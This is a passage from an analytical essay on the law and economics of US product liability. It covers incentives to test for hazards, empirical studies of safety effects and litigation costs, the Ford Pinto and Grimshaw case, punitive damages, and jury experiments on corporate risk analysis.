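In the middle row, customers cannot compare sellers, so competition is not enough, because a company cannot charge more for a safer product if customers cannot see the difference. The last row is the main case for strict liability, but Shavell noted an exception. Customers who underestimate a risk of death will still buy too much, because no payment can compensate them for dying.

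In this model, strict liability means paying for every injury the product causes, which is close to what courts call absolute liability. In practice, manufacturers pay only for injuries caused by defects. If the $100 machine passes the risk-benefit test, its manufacturer owes nothing for the remaining $20 of injuries, and the price stays at $100. Shavell's argument about quantity therefore supports a wider rule than the one American courts apply. He was cautious about using it to explain the law, and suggested that the growth of manufacturers' liability might be undesirable if it led to too many expensive disputes.

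However, one consequence of Shavell's model still holds when liability requires a defect. He pointed out that negligence works badly for any decision the court leaves out of its standard of care, such as how much research to do into safety technology. If judges do not examine how much research a company does, the company will do too little. Judges might not examine it because they have trouble deciding how much would have been enough.

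### The incentive to look for dangers

In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), Shavell models an injurer that does not know at first how dangerous its activity is and can decide whether to find out before choosing its precautions. According to the summary in Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014), strict liability leads a risk-neutral, uninsured injurer to acquire the right amount of information and then take the right care. Negligence has the same result if the court requires the injurer to have found out what was worth finding out, or judges its care as if it had. Other negligence rules can lead the injurer to acquire too little information or too much.

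Suppose a company is about to sell a product whose design has a 20% chance of containing a hidden hazard. If the hazard exists, it will cause $50 million of harm. The company can remove it before sale for $15 million, and a $2 million test will show for certain whether it exists. Assume also that the company can pay for all the harm and that victims can trace their injuries to the product.

| What the company does | Expected cost if it pays for all harm |
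|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% of $50 million = $10 million |
| Fixes the design without testing | $15 million |
| Tests, and fixes the design only if necessary | $2 million + 20% of $15 million = $5 million |

The company tests because doing nothing would cost $10 million, while testing first would cost $3 million plus the price of the test. It would therefore pay up to $7 million for the test. Because the company bears every cost, its cheapest choice is also the cheapest for everyone together.

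Now suppose the court judges the company only on what it actually knew. The company pays nothing if it does not test, because it does not know about the hazard. Testing has an expected cost of $5 million, because a company that finds the hazard must either remove it or pay for the harm. The company therefore saves money by not testing, and the victims bear the expected $10 million of harm. Even a free test would be unattractive, because it would still bring a 20% chance of a $15 million repair.

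This result holds even if the company does not have to pay for all harm. A fix that costs $15 million and prevents $50 million of harm is worth making, so a design without it is defective under the risk-benefit test once the jury takes the hazard into account. If the hazard would cause only $12 million of harm, the design would not be defective and the company would pay nothing, but the test would also have given it no reason to change the design.

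The version of imputed knowledge a court adopts therefore affects whether a company has reason to test. If nobody has run the $2 million test, nobody knows of the hazard at the time of sale, so on a strict reading of Wade's version the company would again do best not to test. To give it a reason to test, the law must at least treat it as knowing about dangers that a feasible test could have revealed. The companies in *Beshada* faced an even stricter rule, which Pashman defended partly because it would encourage safety research.

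### A duty to test

Reasonable care can include a duty to test, so negligence law does not judge a company only on what it knew. In the example, testing first costs $5 million in total and avoids $10 million of expected harm, so a company that skips the test is careless under Hand's formula. If the hazard then appears, the company must pay the $50 million. It therefore faces the same choice as under strict liability, between a cost of $5 million and an expected cost of $10 million, so it tests.

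This works only if the court can reconstruct the decision. A claimant relying on the duty to test would have to prove:

- that a suitable test existed when the company sold the product
- roughly what the test would have cost
- how likely the hazard would have seemed to a reasonable company before anyone tested for it
- that the test would have revealed the hazard
- that knowing about it should have led the company to change the design.

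The hazard's likelihood may be the hardest estimate to prove. At the costs in the example, testing is cheaper than doing nothing if the chance of a hazard is more than about 6%. The company's expert might say any sensible engineer would have put it at 3%, and the claimant's expert might say 20%. By the time of the trial, everyone knows the hazard was there, which makes it difficult to judge how likely it had seemed years earlier.

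Companies will take these difficulties into account. If claimants have a 40% chance of proving everything on the list, the company's expected cost of not testing falls from $10 million to $4 million. Testing first costs $5 million, so the company will not test. When the law imputes knowledge of the hazard, the claimant does not have to show what a test would have cost or why the company should have suspected anything. In a state that excuses undiscoverable dangers, the parties may still argue about whether a test could have found the hazard, but the court in *Feldman* put the burden of proof on the manufacturer.

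Negligence has some advantages as a source of information. Lando, in *Two Advantages of the Negligence Rule*, points out that it gives victims a reason to produce evidence about what the injurer did, whereas strict liability gives them little. Hemel (2016), in *Tort Law as a Public Good*, values rulings on fault because they add to public knowledge of how to avoid accidents. A strict liability trial over a design still produces evidence about the product, but the claimant does not have to find out which tests the company skipped. Other companies may therefore lose a chance to learn from the mistake, but that loss seems smaller than the loss from a rule that lets a company profit by not testing at all.

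A negligence rule can also encourage too much investigation. Kaplow and Shavell, whose 1992 article Bajtelsmit and Thistle discuss, argued that learning the exact standard of care lets an injurer meet it and escape all liability, including for accidents that happen despite proper care. The information is then worth more to the injurer than to society as a whole.

### When ignorance still pays

Even under strict liability, a manufacturer can have reasons to stay ignorant of its products' dangers. Wendy Wagner, an American legal scholar, argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that companies may avoid studying their products because injured people need scientific evidence to prove that a product made them ill. If the company does no research, that evidence may not exist. Treating the company as if it knew of the danger does not help a claimant who cannot prove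 causation.

In the testing example, suppose victims can trace only 40% of the harm to the product. A strictly liable company then expects to pay $4 million if it does nothing, which is again less than the $5 million it would spend by testing first. A study in its files could also help claimants trace the rest of the harm.

Wagner's objection is most serious for diseases that appear decades later and have several possible causes, and much weaker for a machine that throws a board into someone's stomach. For slow diseases, a court could presume causation when a company failed to run basic tests, and let the company try to prove otherwise. This would restore the incentive to test, although some companies would pay for illnesses their products had not caused. That may be acceptable if the missing test was cheap and only the company could have run it.

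A test may also be too expensive for any one company even when it is worthwhile for the industry. Hemel uses this problem to explain why courts should not treat industry custom as the standard of care, because every company may act rationally and still fail to investigate a useful precaution. If the sales in the example were split equally among ten companies with the same design, each would face a 20% chance of causing $5 million of harm, an expected $1 million. Testing first would cost each company $2 million plus 20% of a $1.5 million fix, or $2.3 million. None would test, although a single shared test would reduce their combined expected cost from $10 million to $5 million. Strict liability at least gives them a reason to pay for the test jointly, which they would not have if ignorance excused them all.

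Insurance can also discourage an injurer from investigating its risks. Bajtelsmit and Thistle extended the earlier models to injurers who dislike risk and can buy liability insurance. An injurer that stays ignorant can insure at a price based on the average risk, while one that investigates may learn that its activity is the dangerous kind and face higher costs. If avoiding that gamble matters more to it than choosing the right precautions, it may refuse even free information. This can happen under both strict liability and negligence, so it is not a reason to prefer negligence. Bajtelsmit and Thistle also note that insurers commonly renew liability policies every year and can raise the premium after a bad claims record, which preserves part of the incentive.

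### Dangers that no test could find

The incentive argument is weakest when nobody could have discovered the danger. Economists treat this as a separate problem, and Ben-Shahar's survey of the economic literature, *Causation and Forseeability* (1997), has a separate section on unforeseeability. He also wrote an article on whether products liability should be based on hindsight. The objection to hindsight is that a company cannot respond to information it does not have. Bajtelsmit and Thistle likewise assume, when they measure the value of information, that learning about a risk cannot affect precautions already chosen.

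In the example, if the test did not exist, the company could either do nothing, at an expected cost of $10 million, or spend $15 million on a fix that would probably be unnecessary. It would do nothing whether or not it was liable, so liability would compensate the victims but would not make the product safer.

Liability could still affect whether the company sells the product. If sales would bring in $8 million more than production costs, a company that has to pay for the harm will cancel the launch, and on these figures it should. But the company can make this decision only if it knows there is a 20% chance of a $50 million hazard that it cannot test for. If, as Wade argued in his objection about insurance, it cannot estimate the chance, it may charge too much or abandon a product worth selling. Judging designs in hindsight may also discourage research after the sale, since the company's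 own discoveries could show that everything it had sold was defective.

The better argument for hindsight is that courts have trouble distinguishing dangers that no one could have discovered from dangers that no one tried to discover. A company that has not looked will naturally say that there was nothing to find, but it gains nothing by saying so if hindsight applies to both. *Feldman*'s solution seems better on the whole. It excuses undiscoverable dangers but makes the company prove that they were undiscoverable, so a company that chose not to test loses on that point if the evidence is unclear.

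### When users could prevent the harm more cheaply

The user of a product is sometimes better placed than the manufacturer to prevent an accident. The owner of a power mower can easily keep his feet away from the blade, and only he decides how often to mow. If the manufacturer paid for every injury, the owner would have less reason to be careful.

Shavell proposed combining strict liability with contributory negligence, a defence that defeats a careless victim's claim. Users then take proper care because they bear their own losses if they are careless, and the manufacturer takes proper care because it pays for the remaining accidents. This does not stop people from using the product too often. A careful mower owner who can claim compensation for any accident has no reason to mow less often, even though each session adds to the risk. For durable goods such as mowers and industrial machines,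 Shavell found that strict liability with this defence is never fully efficient. A negligence rule is efficient for such goods if customers know at least the average risk, but no rule is efficient if they misjudge it.

Shavell proved that, for accidents between strangers, no liability rule based on the losses and the care each side took can make both sides choose the right level of activity. Each side would have to bear the whole loss, and they cannot both do so. The choice of rule therefore depends on whose activity it is more important to control.

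However, users can rarely investigate a design's hidden dangers more cheaply than the manufacturer can. Every unit shares the design, so one test by the manufacturer covers them all. If the company in the example sells its product to 1,000 factories, the expected harm is $10,000 at each. No factory would spend $2 million to investigate that risk, and if several did, they would be paying for the same test. The manufacturer can also change the design after the test, while a factory can usually only buy something else or add its own protection.

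Even when both sides know of a danger, the manufacturer may be able to prevent it more cheaply. A device to stop Kimwood's sander from throwing out boards, for example, cost far less than the automatic feeder a buyer could have installed to keep workers out of the boards' way. But a factory owner is better placed than the manufacturer to notice and replace a worn blade. Calabresi and Hirschoff's test would leave the loss with the owner if such a blade injured someone, and Traynor likewise limited his rule to a product's safety in "normal and proper use".

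## Whether product liability makes products safer

In theory, liability gives manufacturers a reason to test their products and remove dangers, but the theory does not show how much safer products become. Shavell, whose models support much of this theory, came to doubt that the effect is large. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell argued that for many products, especially widely sold ones, making manufacturers liable to their customers probably costs more than it is worth.

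One argument for doubting that product liability makes products safer starts with the precautions manufacturers would take without it. A company that injures its customers loses sales, and regulators set safety rules for cars, drugs, aircraft and many household goods. Liability improves safety only when it leads a company to take a precaution that it would not have taken because of customers or regulators. A shield that stops a lawnmower from throwing stones might be an example, if buyers do not understand its value and regulators overlook it. But a court may lack the same information and overlook it too.

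Polinsky and Shavell gave electronic stability control as an example of the market working, because carmakers were adopting it in response to buyers' demand before the government required it. Pickups like the one in *Kim v. Toyota* got it later, and Toyota was not held liable in that case for selling the truck without it.

Polinsky and Shavell thought liability more useful for products with few buyers, because these attract less attention from the press and regulators, and for products that injure strangers, who cannot punish the company by buying from someone else. They argued that even a system that applied the law correctly might not justify its cost, so their argument did not depend on juries making mistakes or awarding too much.

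### Aircraft, cars and vaccines

Their evidence came mainly from studies of three products during the 1970s and 1980s, when lawsuits against manufacturers increased sharply.

Robert Martin, a lawyer who had represented the manufacturer Beech Aircraft, compared fatal accident trends for small aircraft outside scheduled airline service from 1950 to 1969, before strict liability applied to aircraft makers, and from 1970 to 1989. The accident rate fell in both periods, but more slowly in the second, when the industry's spending on liability claims rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. Andrew Craig also found no sign that the lawsuits had made flying safer. Neither could show what would have happened without the lawsuits, and a rate that has already fallen a long way may be harder to reduce further.

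John Graham used regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors, to study whether liability reduced deaths among car occupants from 1950 to 1988. He measured liability by the number of reported court cases about how well cars protect people in a crash. He found that any benefit was "too small and subtle to be detected". He also examined five safety problems in detail, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, and concluded that liability had not been necessary for any of the improvements, although it had often contributed and had sometimes brought them about sooner.

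Richard Manning studied the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. Its manufacturers faced an average of two lawsuits a year from 1978 to 1980 and 217 a year from 1985 to 1987. The vaccine stayed essentially the same, but liability raised its price twentyfold, and over a million fewer preschool children received it.

A study can fail to detect an effect that is large enough to matter. If 40,000 people a year died on the roads and liability prevented 1% of those deaths, it would save 400 lives a year, but a regression on national totals could easily miss an effect of that size.

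### What lawsuits cost

The costs of product liability are easier to measure than its effect on safety. A national survey by the consultancy Tillinghast-Towers Perrin found that injured people receive 46 cents of every dollar that defendants pay in tort cases. Other estimates collected by Polinsky and Shavell range from 37 cents in asbestos cases to 57 cents in Texas tort cases. At 46 cents, each dollar that reaches a victim costs about $1.17 in legal and administrative expenses. Polinsky and Shavell rounded this to a dollar and compared the system to a cash machine that charges $100 to withdraw $100. For the childhood vaccine, the cost was about five dollars for each dollar of compensation.

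Many victims also have insurance, and their insurers can often reclaim part of what a lawsuit brings in. *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2010), the main reply to Polinsky and Shavell, uses an example to show that what is left can still matter to the victim. A driver breaks his shoulder in a crash caused by defective brakes, and his insurance doesn't cover $70,000 of his losses. He settles for $60,000, of which his lawyer takes $20,000 and his insurer $10,000. The $30,000 he keeps is less than half of his uncovered loss, but it may be very important to him.

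The cash-machine comparison describes liability better as a form of insurance than as a way of preventing accidents. If the threat of a lawsuit makes a company fix a design, the injuries this prevents never appear as payments to victims. The estimates also mostly cover tort cases in general, so they do not show whether a strict liability claim over a design costs more or less than a negligence claim.

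Legal costs also raise prices. In an earlier model, Shavell assumed that lawsuits cost nothing and found that strict liability corrected the purchases of customers who misjudged a risk. Polinsky and Shavell instead assumed that each side's legal costs equal a third of the loss from injuries.

The earlier machine has a full cost of $120, with $100 for production and an average of $20 for injuries. Without liability, it sells for $100. A customer who underestimates the risk by half adds $10 for injuries and puts the total cost at $110, which is $10 too low. With liability, the manufacturer charges $126.67 to cover production, damages and its own legal costs. The same customer adds $3.33 for her own expected legal costs and puts the total at $130, which is $10 too high.

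| Customers underestimate the risk by | Perceived cost without liability | Perceived cost with liability |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $5 too low | $11.67 too high |
| 50% | $10 too low | $10 too high |
| 75% | $15 too low | $8.33 too high |

On these assumptions, which include a straight-line demand curve, liability improves purchases only if customers underestimate the risk by more than 50% or overestimate it by more than 100%. Polinsky and Shavell thought errors this large were generally unlikely. However, they assumed that the manufacturer pays for every injury. If it pays only for injuries caused by defects, liability corrects fewer mistaken purchases but also adds less to the price.

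Higher prices can make people less safe. Randy Nelson and James Drews (2008) found that strict liability increased accidents in small aircraft because it reduced sales of new planes, so people kept flying older, more dangerous ones.

### Strict liability compared with what?

Goldberg and Zipursky objected that none of the studies compared liability with no liability. Manufacturers had been liable in negligence since *MacPherson*, long before the lawsuits of the 1970s. In their view, the studies could at most show how much courts improved safety by moving from negligence to liability for defects. They could not show how safe toasters would be if a woman burned by one had no claim even if she could prove that the manufacturer had ignored the risk of fire.

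In their rejoinder, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) objected that their critics had misrepresented their position, since they had never proposed abolishing liability for all widely sold products. They also argued that the distinction between negligence and strict liability does not help their critics, because if negligence had made companies take precautions, strict liability should have made them take more, and accidents should have fallen.

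This argument is not convincing, because in Shavell's own 1980 model negligence and strict liability lead sellers to take the same care if courts can tell what proper care is. Negligence might therefore prevent a great many accidents while the move to strict liability prevented few more. Polinsky and Shavell assumed that courts applying negligence would miss some worthwhile precautions. Even so, finding no effect from the move would show only that those precautions matter little, and not how much safety negligence itself had produced.

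Goldberg and Zipursky's objection defends liability in general, but it makes the studies a bigger problem for supporters of strict liability. If the studies measure the move away from negligence, they provide no evidence that products became safer when courts stopped accepting a manufacturer's care as a defence. Goldberg and Zipursky could accept that result, since they were defending some form of product liability, "whether fault-based or defect-based".

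The evidence against strict liability is still weak. Martin used spending on claims and Graham used counts of cases, but both measures can rise for reasons unrelated to the legal standard, such as larger awards or lawyers being more willing to take cases. Strict liability for designs also closely resembles negligence in much of the country, so researchers may have been looking for the effect of a small change.

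The two sides also disagreed about who bore the burden of proof. Goldberg and Zipursky thought it unreasonable to abandon a body of law because a few studies with rough measures had found no effect. Polinsky and Shavell replied that courts had never offered serious evidence for the law, and that their critics could not cite one study showing that product liability had reduced accident rates. Goldberg and Zipursky cited interviews with executives of large companies, published by George Eads and Peter Reuter in 1983. The interviews suggested that liability influenced design decisions more than regulation or reputation did, but that companies often could not tell from it what to change. Polinsky and Shavell had left out such surveys because they do not measure accidents.

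Goldberg and Zipursky objected that if liability and regulation duplicate each other, this is as much a reason to cut regulation as to cut liability. Polinsky and Shavell did not answer this well. They replied that they had taken existing regulation as given, and that better regulation would probably make liability even less useful. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that legislators and agencies cannot gather the information they need to write good rules for fast-moving fields such as AI, and that general tort law suits these fields better. If Dickinson is right, Polinsky and Shavell's argument is weakest for new products, because it depends on strong regulation.

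### Lawsuits and new designs

Liability may also affect safety through the new products that companies develop. In the pioneering 1993 study, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared large American companies in the 1980s and found that those with higher liability insurance costs also tended to do more research and development (as described in Galasso and Luo, 2019, *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*). This suggests that liability encourages safer designs more than it discourages new ones. But a comparison of different companies cannot rule out that firms with novel products simply need both more research and more insurance. Premiums also reflect negligence claims, not just strict liability claims.

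Galasso and Luo found the opposite effect in a special case. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants caused widespread problems. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. Implants brought large chemical companies little revenue compared with this risk, so many stopped supplying implant makers.

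Using American patents from 1985 to 1995, Galasso and Luo compared implants with other medical devices before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They left out jaw and breast implants because those products had caused the lawsuits. Patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices, and the version of the paper published in 2022 also reports a large fall. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which had better access to foreign suppliers, so a general loss of interest in implants is an unlikely explanation. Congress exempted most suppliers to implant makers from liability in 1998, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

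The 2019 draft puts the cost of the lost devices at at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the injuries those devices might have caused. This is good evidence that liability can do harm when it falls on the wrong company. It is weak evidence about the effects of liability for a manufacturer's own designs, because DuPont had not designed the implants.

A later study, Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024 working paper; journal version 2026), examines lawsuits against the device makers themselves. It followed 45 leading companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a major group of lawsuits, typically for about seven years, it was about 40% less likely to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval of a new device in the same category. Applications recovered after the lawsuits ended, and applications in other categories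 did not fall.

The newer devices also appeared to be safer. Galasso and Luo looked at the malfunctions, injuries and deaths later reported for each company's new devices. The share of reports involving injury or death was 21 percentage points lower for devices from the litigation period than for earlier ones, and 47 points lower for devices introduced afterwards. The number of serious reports also fell. But Galasso and Luo did not know how often doctors used each device, and doctors may have avoided using the newer ones on the sickest patients.

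Lawyers advise companies to be careful about redesigning a product during litigation, because claimants may use the change as evidence against them. Galasso and Luo suggest that this worry may explain part of the delay in launching new devices. If so, Justice Mosk was too optimistic in *Ault* when he assumed that admitting such evidence would not discourage large manufacturers from making improvements.

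Their data also support Goldberg and Zipursky's view that lawsuits and regulation work together. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let manufacturers of about a hundred kinds of device report many problems to an unpublished database. Published reports were associated with more lawsuits, but unpublished ones were not. Claimants seem to depend on information the regulator collects, so removing either system would probably change how well the other works.

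Viscusi later warned against measuring only the safety of existing products. In the Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (2012), he pointed out that a new product may be safer than the one it replaces but pose an unfamiliar risk. If courts are harsher on unfamiliar risks, liability may keep the safer product off the market.

### Looking for the effect of design liability

The ideal study would compare injuries from similar products in places where a manufacturer's care in choosing a design is a defence and places where it is not. Among American states, Indiana and North Carolina require proof of carelessness and California does not, but comparing them is difficult because a manufacturer usually sells the same design across the country. If it fits a guard to a machine because of California's rule, workers in Indiana get the guard too, so injury rates in the two states may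 look the same even if the rule worked.

The effects of tort reform, meaning statutes that limit lawsuits or damages, also cannot be attributed to the standard for judging designs, because such statutes often cap damages or restrict several kinds of claim at once. In one study of tort reform, Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd (2007) found that product liability increases accidental deaths by making goods and services that improve safety more expensive. Galasso and Luo (2017) studied state reforms of doctors' liability for malpractice. They found that medical-device patenting fell in states that reduced this liability, perhaps because doctors had less reason to buy devices that prevent injuries.

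Studying a nationwide change in the law on design claims avoids the problem of products crossing state lines. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the United States Supreme Court held that medical devices that had passed the FDA's most demanding review were exempt from state liability claims over features the agency had reviewed, typically their design. Lawsuits over these devices became less common afterwards. Galasso and Luo found that before the ruling, active litigation was associated with a fall of 12 percentage points in a company's yearly chance of applying to introduce a new device. After the ruling, they found almost no fall. They suggest that the remaining lawsuits may have concerned manufacturing defects, which give a company less reason to reconsider its designs.

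This study comes closest of these to isolating design liability, but its later estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall as large as before. It also measures how many new devices companies introduced, not how many people the devices injured. And because *Riegel* blocked both negligence and strict liability claims over these designs, the study cannot show whether manufacturers would make safer devices if they were liable despite careful reasoning than if they could offer that reasoning as a defence.

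## Where a company's reasoning still counts

Strict liability determines whether a manufacturer must compensate someone hurt by a defective design. A jury in the same case may also have to decide whether the company was negligent, whether it deceived anyone and whether it deserves punishment, and the answers can depend on what its managers knew and decided. Even for proving that the design was defective, a claimant's best evidence often comes from the company's own files.

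### How the reasoning reaches the jury

Claimants can plead negligence alongside strict liability. Richard Grimshaw did so in the best-known American design case, which concerned the Ford Pinto's fuel tank. The family of the woman driving the car went to the jury on strict liability alone. A negligence claim lets both sides examine the company's decision. The claimant can show that engineers went ahead after a failed test, and the company can show that it took the precautions a careful manufacturer would have taken.

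Fraud depends even more on what the company's staff knew, because the claimant must show that they knew the truth and misstated or concealed it. In *BMW v. Gore*, which appears in Open Casebook's *Torts*, Dr Ira Gore discovered that BMW had repainted his new car before sale without telling him or the dealer. BMW had not disclosed the repair because it cost only $601.37, about 1.5% of the car's price. A manufacturer that hides failed crash tests could face a similar claim. An honest belief that nothing was wrong would be a defence to that claim, although it is no defence to a design claim.

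Internal documents can also prove that a safer design was feasible. One exhibit in the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981) was a February 1971 Ford engineering study, which estimated that moving a fuel tank above the rear axle, with a shield, would cost about $10 and placing one tank inside another about $5. Ford objected that the study concerned a different car planned for four years later, but a former Ford engineer testified that the figures applied equally to the Pinto. Such an estimate is evidence of the cost of the alternative design, regardless of how the managers used it.

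In *USA Trends and Developments* (2026), the defence lawyers Ulmer, Phillips and Walton expect claimants to use the same kind of evidence against AI products. They imagine an application whose maker leaves the safety filters off by default because visible filters reduce user engagement. At trial, the claimants compare the product the company released with the one it could have released, and support the comparison with internal emails and test results.

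### Punitive damages and their limits

Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish very bad conduct and deter others from it. California allows them for "oppression, fraud, or malice". According to *Grimshaw*, malice includes "conscious disregard" of the probability of injury, even if the defendant did not wish to hurt anyone. The claimant must therefore show that the defendant knew its conduct would probably have dangerous consequences and deliberately failed to avoid them. Since 1987 California has also required clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the one for compensation. Most other states have similar rules, though a few hardly allow punitive damages at all.

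The United States Constitution limits the size of punitive damages. Gore put his loss at $4,000 and showed that BMW had sold 983 repainted cars as new, so he asked for $4 million in punitive damages. The jury awarded that amount, and Alabama's highest court halved it. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that even $2 million, 500 times Gore's loss, was grossly excessive. It told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm, and what civil penalties the law provides for similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court added that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. Since *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), a jury may consider harm to other people when judging how bad the conduct was, but may not punish the defendant directly for that harm.

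### The Pinto's fuel tank

Ford began designing the Pinto in 1968. It wanted a car that weighed no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. Ford rushed the project and did the styling before much of the engineering. Small cars in Europe and Japan usually had the fuel tank above the rear axle, but the Pinto's styling put it behind the axle, with only nine or ten inches of space to absorb a crash. A housing in front of the tank had exposed bolt heads that could puncture it.

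In Ford's crash tests, Pinto prototypes hit from behind at 21 miles per hour leaked fuel, and so did a production car driven into a barrier at the same speed. Modified Pintos with a stronger rear structure or a rubber bladder in the tank passed similar tests. The individual fixes cost between $1.80 and about $10 a car. For $15.30 a car, Ford could have combined several of them and made the tank safe when a large car hit the Pinto at 34 to 38 miles per hour.

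On 28 May 1972 Lilly Gray was driving the 13-year-old Grimshaw along a California freeway in a six-month-old Pinto. The carburettor float, soaked with petrol, sank and flooded the engine, and the car stalled. A Ford Galaxie hit it from behind at between 28 and 37 miles per hour, and flames filled the Pinto. Gray died a few days later. Grimshaw survived with severe burns to his face and body, and lost parts of several fingers and an ear.

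The trial lasted six months. The main witness against Ford was Harley Copp, a former executive who had run its crash-testing programme. He testified that top managers knew the tank was vulnerable and could be fixed cheaply, but went ahead to save money. Copp also said Ford had forced him to retire early because he spoke out about safety; Ford blamed absences and poor work. The jurors saw a report from an April 1971 management meeting. It recommended that Ford wait until 1976, instead of 1974, to fit all its cars with protective "flak suits" or bladders, which cost $4 to $8 a car. The delay would save $20.9 million.

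Most of this evidence concerned Ford's knowledge and motives, which mattered to the claim for punitive damages. The judge instructed the jury on defect using just the consumer-expectations test, because the California Supreme Court had decided *Barker* only about two weeks before the case went to the jury. Ford offered accident records from Washington State to show that Pintos were no more likely than other cars to burn people. The judge excluded the records because they covered few Pinto fires and were of doubtful quality.

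The jury awarded Grimshaw $2,516,000 in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. It awarded Gray's family $559,680 in compensation; California law did not allow them punitive damages for her death. The trial judge gave Grimshaw a choice between accepting $3.5 million in punitive damages, about 1.4 times his compensation, and facing a new trial. The appeal court upheld the reduced award, noting that Ford was worth $7.7 billion and had made over $983 million after tax in 1976. The jury's punitive award was about 50 times Grimshaw's compensation and would almost certainly be unconstitutional today.

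Ford's best argument on appeal was that the judge had defined malice too broadly by telling jurors they could infer it from conscious disregard of the "possible results" of Ford's conduct. Ford pointed out that a safer alternative is almost always possible, so nearly every design decision consciously disregards some possible injury. The court agreed that the instruction should have said "probable", but let the verdict stand because Grimshaw's lawyers had argued that injuries were virtually certain and the judge had told jurors that the law did not require the safest possible car. The correction gives some protection to a company that leaves a small risk in a product after weighing it, but less to one that sells millions of units, because even a small risk in each makes some injuries probable.

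### What the famous memo was for

In the popular account, Ford calculated that paying for burned customers would be cheaper than fixing the Pinto. The account comes largely from Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), which blamed an eight-year delay on a cost-benefit analysis that put a dollar value on human life. The magazine also published the calculation in *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977).

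| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| Cars and light trucks to modify | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

The benefits come to $49.5 million, far less than the cost. But the heading shows that the calculation was about leaks in a rollover test, not a car hitting a Pinto from behind.

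The law professor Gary Schwartz set out the history in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford's staff wrote the memo in 1973 for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, which was considering a rollover rule. By then the Grays' Pinto had burned. The 12.5 million vehicles were a year's sales for the whole American industry, not Ford alone. According to a teaching case from AGSM, an Australian business school, the $200,000 came from NHTSA's own figures, which consisted mostly of lost productivity. It was not an estimate of what Ford would pay in lawsuits.

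The memo does not seem to have influenced the *Grimshaw* jury either. Ford told the appeal court that the trial judge had excluded it. The court did not dispute this, but replied that other documents showed Ford delaying safety features because of their cost. Ford's account conflicts with Viscusi (2015), who writes in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* that the claimants used the memo in court to portray Ford as callous.

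Schwartz also found far fewer deaths than the legend suggested. NHTSA had counted 27 in rear-end Pinto fires. His article later led WardsAuto, a trade publication, to correct a reference to exploding Pintos. These findings do not clear Ford. Schwartz thought some of the criticism of the tank was fair, and the April 1971 report did recommend delaying a cheap safety measure to save money, though the popular account wrongly based that complaint on a different document.

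### Do jurors punish the analysis itself?

Juries have punished other carmakers after seeing similar calculations. In 1973 an engineer named Edward Ivey estimated for General Motors that preventing all fatal fuel fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury heard about his memo in the case of six people who had been severely burned when a drunk driver hit their 1979 Chevrolet Malibu from behind. The jury awarded them $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. One juror complained that the victims were "just like numbers" to the company. The judge later cut the punitive damages to about $1.1 billion.

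Such cases cannot show that the analysis caused the award, because the jurors also saw terrible injuries and cheap alternatives. Viscusi therefore ran an experiment with 489 adults eligible for jury service, reported in *Corporate risk analysis* (2000). Each read about a carmaker that had decided against changing an electrical system. In the main scenarios, the change would have cost $40 million, or $400 a vehicle, and prevented ten expected deaths, at $4 million for each life saved. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000, and the company had since corrected the design. Participants read standard instructions on punitive damages, then decided whether to award any and how much.

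What varied was how the company had made its decision. A sequel with 206 more people added two further versions.

| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis; it thought any risk insignificant | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, the amount of the court award | about the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, NHTSA's figure | no fewer | $10 million |
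| Analysis that played no part in the decision (sequel) | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis presented as part of a wider safety programme (sequel) | 76% | $1 million |

The change would have cost $4 million for each life saved, and NHTSA valued a life at $3 million, so the company had made the choice the regulator would have reached by its own method. Jurors still gave it the heaviest punishment. Viscusi suggests that they treated the company's figure as an anchor and felt they had to exceed it. He also thinks jurors compare one identifiable death with the small cost of fixing one car, and overlook the cost of fixing every car.

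*The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, by the psychologist MacCoun, accepted the results but questioned Viscusi's explanation. Viscusi had attributed them to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. But every participant knew that the accident had happened, and there was no evidence that those who read about an analysis thought the accident had been more likely than the others did. MacCoun thought the results might instead reflect a clash between the values of risk analysis and ordinary ideas of blame. He added that such experiments can show that a bias exists but not how large it is in real trials. Viscusi had also tested individuals, and MacCoun noted that groups are somewhat less prone to hindsight bias.

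The companies being compared also differed in what they knew. The company that did no analysis did not think the risk was significant, while those that did one had estimated how many people would die. The law treats knowledge of a danger as a reason for punishment, so some of the increase from $1 million may be jurors applying the legal standard. That cannot explain the increase from $3.5 million to $10 million, because those two companies knew the same things and the second had valued lives more highly. Viscusi's anchoring explanation seems best for that increase, which is the more troubling part of his results.

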